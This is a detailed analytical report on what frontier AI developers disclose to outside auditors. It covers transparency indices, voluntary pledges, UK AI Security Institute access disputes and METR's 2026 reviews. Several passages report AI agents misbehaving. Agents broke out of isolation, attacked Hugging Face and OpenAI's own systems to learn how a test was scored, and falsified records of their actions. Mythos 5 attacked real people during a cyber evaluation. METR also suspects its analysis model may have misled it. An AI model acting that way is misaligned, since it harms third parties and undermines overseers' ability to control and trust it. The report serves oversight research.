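Part of the gap between 54 and 25 points comes from how the researchers gathered the information, so it may overstate the effect of taking part. A company that writes its own report can reveal things no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff, while the researchers can credit the others only with what is already public. For 59 percent of the items on data, computing power and other inputs to the model, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

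Companies that are already more open may also be more willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues checked this with six items that depend on something inherently public, such as open model weights, a change log or terms of use. Sending a report shouldn't help much with these, because the researchers could find them anyway. The companies that sent reports averaged 4.6 of the 6, and those that didn't averaged 3.5. That is a gap of about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the full index. Existing openness probably explains a good deal of the 29-point gap, but six items and 13 companies are too few to show precisely how much.

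IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also raise the participants' average a lot. The other four participants average 36.5. Anthropic, which did not send a report, scored 46, higher than any of those four.

Developers disclosed an average of 16.6 new items per company in 2024, which is good evidence that asking for a report brings out information. But these developers had agreed to take part, so the result doesn't show that a reluctant developer would reveal as much if pressed.

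Showing a developer its draft score also helps. In 2025 the 13 companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 items after they saw their drafts. These changes raised the average score by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs' score by 19. An auditor that sends a developer a draft finding and asks for corrections may well receive information it didn't get from its first request.

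### What the index shows developers leaving out

Even companies that sent reports left out much of what an auditor needs to check a test result. The table shows how many companies met the index's standard for each item.

| Item | All 13 companies | The 7 that sent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, published with the model | 12 | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published with the model | 4 | 3 |
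| Names of outside parties under contract to evaluate risk | 5 | 4 |
| Measured effect of safeguards | 3 | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat capability tests | 2 | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat risk tests | 1 | 1 |
| Code and prompts to repeat safeguard tests | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every developer published capability results, but few published risk results. Wan and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since good capability scores attract customers and risk results could help someone sue. Almost no developer provided what others would need to repeat its tests. The only one that did so for risk tests was IBM, which doesn't compete to build the most dangerous models.

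These counts use strict standards. Developers had to publish risk results with the model, and got no point for publishing them a month later. The items about repeating a test required them to make the code and prompts public, which would be reckless for some questions about biological weapons. A developer with no points on those items might still show the prompts to an auditor in private.

The omission in the last row is harder to excuse, because a developer could measure the overlap and publish a single percentage without revealing any of the training data. No company in the index did so adequately, so an auditor who asks for the figure can't point to another developer in the index that has supplied it.

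Developers were fairly open about what they left out. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 items, and Google did the same for 30. Anthropic used one stock explanation for 27 items, saying the information was proprietary. Google sometimes gave more detailed reasons. It said that describing its training data could help someone poison the data, and that exact computing figures could help rivals work out its methods. Detailed reasons are more useful to an auditor because a developer that objects to sharing exact figures may agree to share a range.

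How a question is framed also affects whether developers answer it. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, although security is one of the most common reasons for withholding information. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, and both had cited security when they withheld other items. Wan and colleagues think developers could give the detail requested with little or no loss of security. They also narrowed several questions that developers had left unanswered in earlier editions. For example, they asked for the five largest sources of training data instead of every source.

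Auditors checking a biology claim can use STREAM, a more specialised standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked reports that were among the most detailed available, so their comparison reflects better practice in the field rather than typical practice.

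### Answers about outside testing

The Future of Life survey has a question about whether the developer had commissioned outside tests of its most capable public model, and six follow-up questions, about pre-release testing and related matters, for developers that had. Z.ai said it had commissioned none. The other four respondents said they had, and named testers that included the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research. Their answers to five of the six follow-up questions are below. A dash means the developer skipped the question, which the survey allowed.

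| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access for any tester | Model without refusal training or filters; visible chain of thought if needed | Model with safety filters off | Model without refusal training or filters | – |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | – | – |
| Who publishes the findings | Varies by tester and by type of test | Company publishes its own summary | – | Tester, after company review; company also publishes a summary |
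| Limits on queries | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | – |
| Keeps testers' queries and the model's answers | Deletes them on request, where feasible | No | – | – |

Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered the sixth question, which was about the testers' financial and other ties to the developer. OpenAI said the US and British government testers and METR had no financial ties to it, apart from free use of its models for the tests. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, but that payment never depends on what they find.

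OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered all six questions, Meta answered two and Anthropic answered one. All four count equally towards the response rate of five in nine. In their answers, two of the nine companies said how long testers had with a model, and three gave the publication terms. A company that skipped a question may still have published the information elsewhere. Anthropic referred the institute to its system cards, where the institute found that British government testers had received an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7 and, for part of the work, its full chain of thought.

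OpenAI ticked five options on publication, the most of any answer. One of them allows testers to publish without its approval, but OpenAI says in a written comment that this covers only work testers run on the model after release. Results from before release need OpenAI's approval, and the company has the final say on what goes into its system cards. A reader who saw only the ticked boxes could think testers had far more freedom than they do.

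Google DeepMind's answer to another question, whether it had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety tests, has a similar problem. It chose the option for companies that had changed the model and described every change in its documentation. But it wrote in its comment that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and that the model card summary didn't mention them. It added that its fuller report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which it regarded as its last new flagship under its safety framework, did give such details. The published survey prints the same comment in OpenAI's column, evidently by mistake, so it's unclear what OpenAI answered.

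The institute can't verify any of these answers and says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It also looked for evidence that outside experts had reviewed each developer's own dangerous-capability tests, including their quality and the conclusions drawn from them. As of June 3, 2026, it had found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' current flagship models. Because it looked at one model per company, this finding doesn't cover METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

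### What developers do with outside findings

Outside evaluators also want to know whether developers acted on their findings. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* provided the first large count in this record. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper that argued for giving auditors deeper access. He and three co-authors drew 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

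Most of those findings didn't call for a response from a particular developer. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent.

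A response counted only if the company described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. If a developer fixed the problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, the finding fell into the 86 percent without a counted response. This surely happens, given the fixes developers have made after government tests. The share of findings that developers ignored must therefore be lower than 86 percent, but public records can't show by how much.

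The 86 percent is a share of findings, not of companies, so one report with ten unanswered findings counts as much as ten reports with one each. It is therefore not the chance that a given developer will ignore a given evaluator. It also does not measure data sharing, since a developer can share all the data an evaluator wants and then do nothing about the results, or fix a problem it refused to discuss.

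Governments did little more with the findings in public. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. Evaluators can't count on a public announcement to tell them what a developer did about a finding, and would do better to ask for a written reply by a set date when they send the finding.

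## Pledges to governments and access for government testers

Most of the largest developers have promised governments in writing that they will test their models with outside help and share some of what they learn. An auditor can cite these promises in a request, and they probably make the company more likely to answer. But few of the promises commit a company to give specific records to a named body by a set date, so a company can usually say it has kept its promises.

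### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in developers from outside the United States. The table lists the promises about evidence in both pledges.

| Pledge | What companies promised | What limits it |
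|---|---|---|
| White House, testing | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by staff and by independent experts | Covers only models more powerful overall than any already released |
| White House, reports | A public report on every significant new model, including its safety evaluations | Dangerous-capability results only as far as it is "responsible" to disclose them |
| White House, governments | To "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies | Sets no deadline and names no document |
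| Seoul, evaluations | To consider the results of internal and external evaluations | "As appropriate" |
| Seoul, confidential detail | To share what they can't publish with trusted actors, including their home governments | "As appropriate" |
| Seoul, outsiders | To explain how governments, academics and others take part in assessing risk | "If at all" |

The promise to publish a report is the most useful to an auditor, because anyone can check whether the report exists and when it appeared. A promise to "work toward" sharing is almost impossible to break, and a promise to share "as appropriate" is nearly as hard to break.

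The Seoul pledge also favours each company's own government. Under it, an American developer should give the confidential detail to the US government. The pledge says companies should consider results from outside evaluators such as independent testers, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Even under the pledge's terms, then, the US government could override any claim a British government tester had on an American model.

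### What safety frameworks add

In Seoul the companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Twenty companies had signed the pledge by December 2025, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve express some intention to have internal or external oversight, and nine set capability thresholds.

A developer can state an intention to have outside oversight and still be free to go without it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company works with third parties to evaluate a model independently if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". To prove that OpenAI had broken this commitment, an evaluator it turned away would have to show that the company had seen a need for deeper testing and that outside testing was feasible. Most of that evidence would be inside OpenAI.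 Google DeepMind's framework says that the company will "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

Anthropic's policy was firmer in the version METR compared. The company said it would notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. It also said it would commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. Neither promise was qualified by "as appropriate", so an auditor could ask for the date of the notice or the name of the reviewer.

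SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed the same twelve developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each developer's framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

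A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 51 percent. The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders. A company that combined the best governance practices would score 75 percent, while the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. At least one competitor had already committed to each of these ordinary corporate practices, so a developer can't easily say they are impossible.

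Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the documents are more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. An auditor should therefore keep a dated copy of the framework in force when the developer ran its tests, because the developer may have changed the version on its website by the time it replies.

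The low scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark came from practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop, and the study measured what companies wrote down rather than what they did. A company can share more than its framework requires. OpenAI, for example, has let British government testers test models before release, although its framework would have allowed it to refuse.

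### How companies scored against their pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at American universities turned the White House pledge's eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to the public disclosures of all sixteen signatories. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

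A zero in Wang's study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The average is best read as a measure of how far the public could check the pledge two years later.

The Seoul pledge allows a simpler count, because a company has either published a safety framework or not. Twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60 percent, had published one ten months after the deadline for the original signatories. METR's list shows no framework for IBM, although IBM ranked first in the 2025 transparency index. A company can evidently be open about how it builds its models without publishing a plan for severe risks. xAI had published only a draft framework by the Paris summit and released the final version that August.

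### Late and missing reports in 2025

AI companies' promise to the White House to publish a report on each significant release led to several disputes in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 and published the first model card for it, a short document on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. People outside the company were already using the model by then, but Google said it considered the release "experimental" and intended to publish the card when the model became generally available.

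In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers such as the UK's institute checked its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5. This addressed whether the model had been tested, but the letter was largely about when the company had told the public. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups saw the staged release as a new way of avoiding the pledge. He also reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all still sharing models with British and American government testers.

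OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. OpenAI said it wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Before the card came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had run dangerous-capability tests, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

Google and OpenAI each relied on a term that the company could define. An auditor can avoid disputes over such terms by defining them in its request. It could ask for the evaluation report on any model by the day someone outside the company can first use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

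### The UK institute's record

Britain set up its testing institute in November 2023, when several developers said they would let governments test models before release. The institute had no power to make them do so. In April 2024, Politico reported that it still couldn't test most leading models before release. Google DeepMind had given it some access. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

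Access soon improved. Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, two months after Clark's comment. The table lists some of the models for which access is on record, and shows how quickly gaps appeared in the record in September 2026.

| Date | Model | Access for the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release |
| November and December 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | Before release, in joint tests with the US institute |
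| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Before release |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Before release |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Before release, with the full chain of thought for part of the work |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | In use in the institute's cyber evaluations |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tested in the week of its release |
| Early September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
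| Late September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reportedly none before release |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear |
| By December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested with cyber safeguards off; unclear whether before release |

For about two years, voluntary access worked fairly well for the institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, better than the questionnaires would suggest. The institute offers developers skilled testing and keeps sensitive findings confidential. It is also part of a government that could regulate the companies. Hersey describes the wider situation as an attempt to avoid strict rules in both countries.

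### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The model has relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. Anthropic had not submitted it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release.

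Anthropic gave only a partial explanation in its announcement, saying that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The British Cabinet Office said that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic, but did not make clear whether the institute had asked for the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

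On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Until then, the episode had looked like an ordinary refusal by a developer. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

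A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. One was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a sensible concern with a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and it justifies a delay but not a permanent ban. But if the delay lasts past the model's release, it prevents a pre-release test just as a refusal would.

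The official's other reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The second part is hard to reconcile with Jones's report that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. American testers may have finished with Astra first, which would fit the policy, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

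The institute's own troubles may also have played a part. During a cyber evaluation in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, 2026). The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. It could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

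The White House request is a more likely cause than concern about the model's power. A developer might well have hesitated in August to send the institute a more powerful model of the same kind, but neither Anthropic nor the US official gave this as a reason, and OpenAI let the institute test Astra, which OpenAI classes as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. For Mythos 5.1, the evidence that the request was the cause is still indirect, because Anthropic has said only that it was coordinating with the US government.

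The record is less clear for the next models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. He also reports the White House request for OpenAI's models, but neither company confirmed what it had done.

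#### How voluntary the companies' compliance was

The companies were in principle free to turn down the White House's request. But in June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. Jones reports that the Department of Commerce had raised concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that had just lost its foreign customers for a time had good reason to treat a request from the same government as close to an order.

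How an auditor can respond to a refusal depends on who objected. If a developer is worried about trade secrets, the auditor can offer stricter confidentiality or ask for less. Neither would have helped the British institute, because it was another government that objected. An auditor who gets a refusal should ask whether any government requested or ordered it, and should record the answer separately from the developer's own reasons. Otherwise a company that was willing to share will look uncooperative, or an unwilling one will be able to blame a government without anyone checking.

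### The reversal in October

The White House changed its position within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

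Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The American decision removed an obstacle to sharing but didn't oblige either company to share.

There is some evidence that OpenAI, at least, then provided access. On December 1 the institute published the results of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers don't get models in that state, so OpenAI must have cooperated. The summary of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't say whether the tests took place before release, so it can't confirm that the institute has regained the access it lost in September.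 The public evidence is weaker for Anthropic. Narayan's statement covered both companies, but neither report of the reversal says that the institute had since received Mythos 5.1.

### Testing by the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to reviews before release. The administration has a voluntary framework for this testing but has declined to publish key documents about it.

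The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. The letter came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked developers to withhold models from the British.

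There are good reasons to keep particular vulnerabilities secret, but it is much harder to justify withholding the framework's terms, such as how long testers get with a model and whether they receive the developer's own raw results. An auditor who doesn't know these terms can't judge how much a US government review adds to the developer's own claims. The auditor would do better to ask the developer for the dates of the review, the versions tested and any written findings it is allowed to share.

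### The 2026 accord and its deadlines

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of what the White House calls "super intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules.

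The accord had four commitments but set no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on December 3. The table lists the commitments and dates as given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and adds a column showing what an outsider could use to check each commitment.

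| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads the team, if the company says |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or auditor discloses it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
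| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting took place, if the company says |

These dates improve on the earlier pledges to share information as appropriate, because a company that has not hired an external auditor by December 31 has clearly missed its commitment. The commitment on the board meeting is weaker, since the companies only have to aim to hold it.

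But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments also don't specify which records the auditors will see or who will read their conclusions. A company could sign a contract on December 31, give the auditor no transcripts until the following summer, and still meet its deadline for hiring an auditor. It could also hire a firm to check whether staff follow written procedures, without ever showing that firm an evaluation result.

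Asking each of the six companies in January for the auditor's name, the scope of the contract and the date of the first report would help show whether the accord has improved sharing. It would also help to ask whether the auditor is new, because the published commitments don't make clear whether a company could count an arrangement it had before signing. METR, for example, already reviews some of Anthropic's work.

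## What METR was given in its 2026 reviews

METR's reviews are the most detailed public record of what developers hand over once they have agreed to share. With its findings, METR usually publishes the terms it worked under, including what the developer supplied, what it withheld and whether it could have stopped publication. Between February and August 2026, METR assessed four developers at once, checked one of Anthropic's written safety arguments, sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic and investigated an accident at OpenAI.

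Anthropic took part in three of these four reviews, and all three were under way in March. The record therefore covers Anthropic much better than it covers any other developer.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR ran the *Frontier Risk Report* as a pilot, with an assessment window from February 16 to March 16. It aimed to assess whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Anyone can pay to test a released model, but METR also needed access to the companies' best internal models and information about how staff used and monitored them, which only the companies could provide.

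Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to those models and answered METR's detailed questionnaire about the models' capabilities, each company's own use of AI and its monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the answers contained information missing from public documents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says companies also reported incidents to METR privately and supplied facts about their models' architecture.

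METR had to rely on the companies' statements for some points. For example, it judged that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Such training might produce reasoning that reads well but doesn't reflect what the model is doing, and an evaluator who can only query the model would struggle to detect this.

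After gathering the evidence, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which came out in May. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a near-final draft. It did not ask for their approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

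The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing an evaluation. Each company could still make METR remove or anonymise any non-public information about the company. METR mentioned a removal in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits is a subjective judgement.

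In a redaction statement at the top of the report, METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR's judgement can infer that the missing material wouldn't have changed those conclusions. But METR also says it removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it didn't mark where they had been.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. That finding is unwelcome for all four companies, but the report gives much less information about which of them had the weakest monitoring, because METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them.

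METR depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected both the design of the pilot and its decisions during it. For instance, it objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful reviewer would probably leave out such claims anyway, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard.

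### The silent exit

Another concession let a company leave the pilot for any reason, with no public record that it had taken part, until it approved non-public information for the report. Approval came after METR had prepared the private reports, so a company could read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

The report lists four participants, but readers can't tell from that list how many companies METR invited or how many started. The completion rate would be 100 percent if four companies started, 80 percent if five did, and 50 percent if eight did. A company that declined at the outset would be missing from the list, just like one that left halfway. An auditor can estimate how much missing participants might change a conclusion, but first has to guess how many there were.

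On its home page, METR lists Amazon and the other four among the companies it has worked with to "pilot frontier risk assessments". It doesn't say which exercise Amazon joined, and the listing isn't evidence that Amazon left this one. But because companies could leave without being named, the list of participants doesn't show whether Amazon joined and then left.

A company's absence matters most when it left because of what the evaluator found. Suppose five companies took part, METR's private report on one was far worse than the rest, and that company withdrew. The public report would then describe only the four better-run companies, and readers might take them as typical of the industry even if every statement in the report were accurate.

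METR could have avoided part of this problem by promising to publish how many companies started, without naming them. But there are so few leading developers that people might have guessed which one had left, and a company worried about exposure might not have joined on those terms.

### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, for an outside analysis of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California's law defines reportable incidents narrowly. METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28 and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

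METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was a fair question, and METR concluded that the test had contributed. The test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

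The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would need answers to most of these questions.

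#### The dates

In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. Fortune also gives a one-week period, July 7 to 13. OpenAI officially set the period at June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed were from July 7 or later, so the senator's description is close to what happened in practice.

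OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13, which fits Hugging Face's own account and the transcripts. But the date range left out much of what OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI. The agents went on compromising its systems after July 13, and other agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. METR could not investigate either activity.

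#### What OpenAI supplied

Two METR employees and one from Redwood expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such transcripts can help reconstruct an attack, but they can't show how many agents came across the message board and did not take part.

METR described such limitations in the draft reports it gave OpenAI, which then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days on site. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time the rule for selecting them was simply to include every run from the period when the agent appeared to have used the main message board. As with the transparency index's draft scores, the developer supplied more information after reading what the reviewer was about to publish.

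METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to the board. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI raised its rate limit tenfold.

METR also checked whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent writing each one. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its set produced well over 95 percent of relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. Some of the rest was missing because the agents' computing environments had reset during the test.

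#### What OpenAI held back

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". METR couldn't query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Restricting access to the model may have been sensible, but it meant that METR could only read what the agents had done. It couldn't test whether the same model would still attack if given a solvable task or different instructions. METR's account of the agents' motives therefore depends on the reasoning they wrote down at the time.

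The team couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure for data and had to ask for each dataset it needed. It also didn't have time to read everything, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). It therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident had run on that same model.

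These analysis agents made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time. In one case, their write-up didn't make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled it elsewhere. The limits on time and staff therefore reduced both the number of findings and their reliability.

#### What METR could publish, and what it found

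METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, so METR paraphrased some passages and marked where it had done so. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. After feedback from OpenAI, METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places. METR says it was aware while drafting that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

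OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR hadn't seen it in advance and didn't check its claims, so an auditor shouldn't treat METR's work as confirming them.

Even so, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and many went ahead after noting in their reasoning that this was outside their task. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, though every case METR found was an obvious, small-scale trial. These findings were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company could have made them without the transcripts.

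On LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. One thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, given that agents had also gained control of some of OpenAI's own computers. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return twice when its first access proved insufficient. A third said no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

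The critics are right about the scope, which OpenAI largely controlled. Their case is weaker on the questions within that scope, because OpenAI gave METR more transcripts than it had planned to and METR could test how complete they were.

### The review of Anthropic's automated-research argument

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR began examining this argument on March 6, when Anthropic sent it a confidential document with some of the evidence. Several months after that, METR reviewed the "factor of 2" statement from a later Anthropic risk report.

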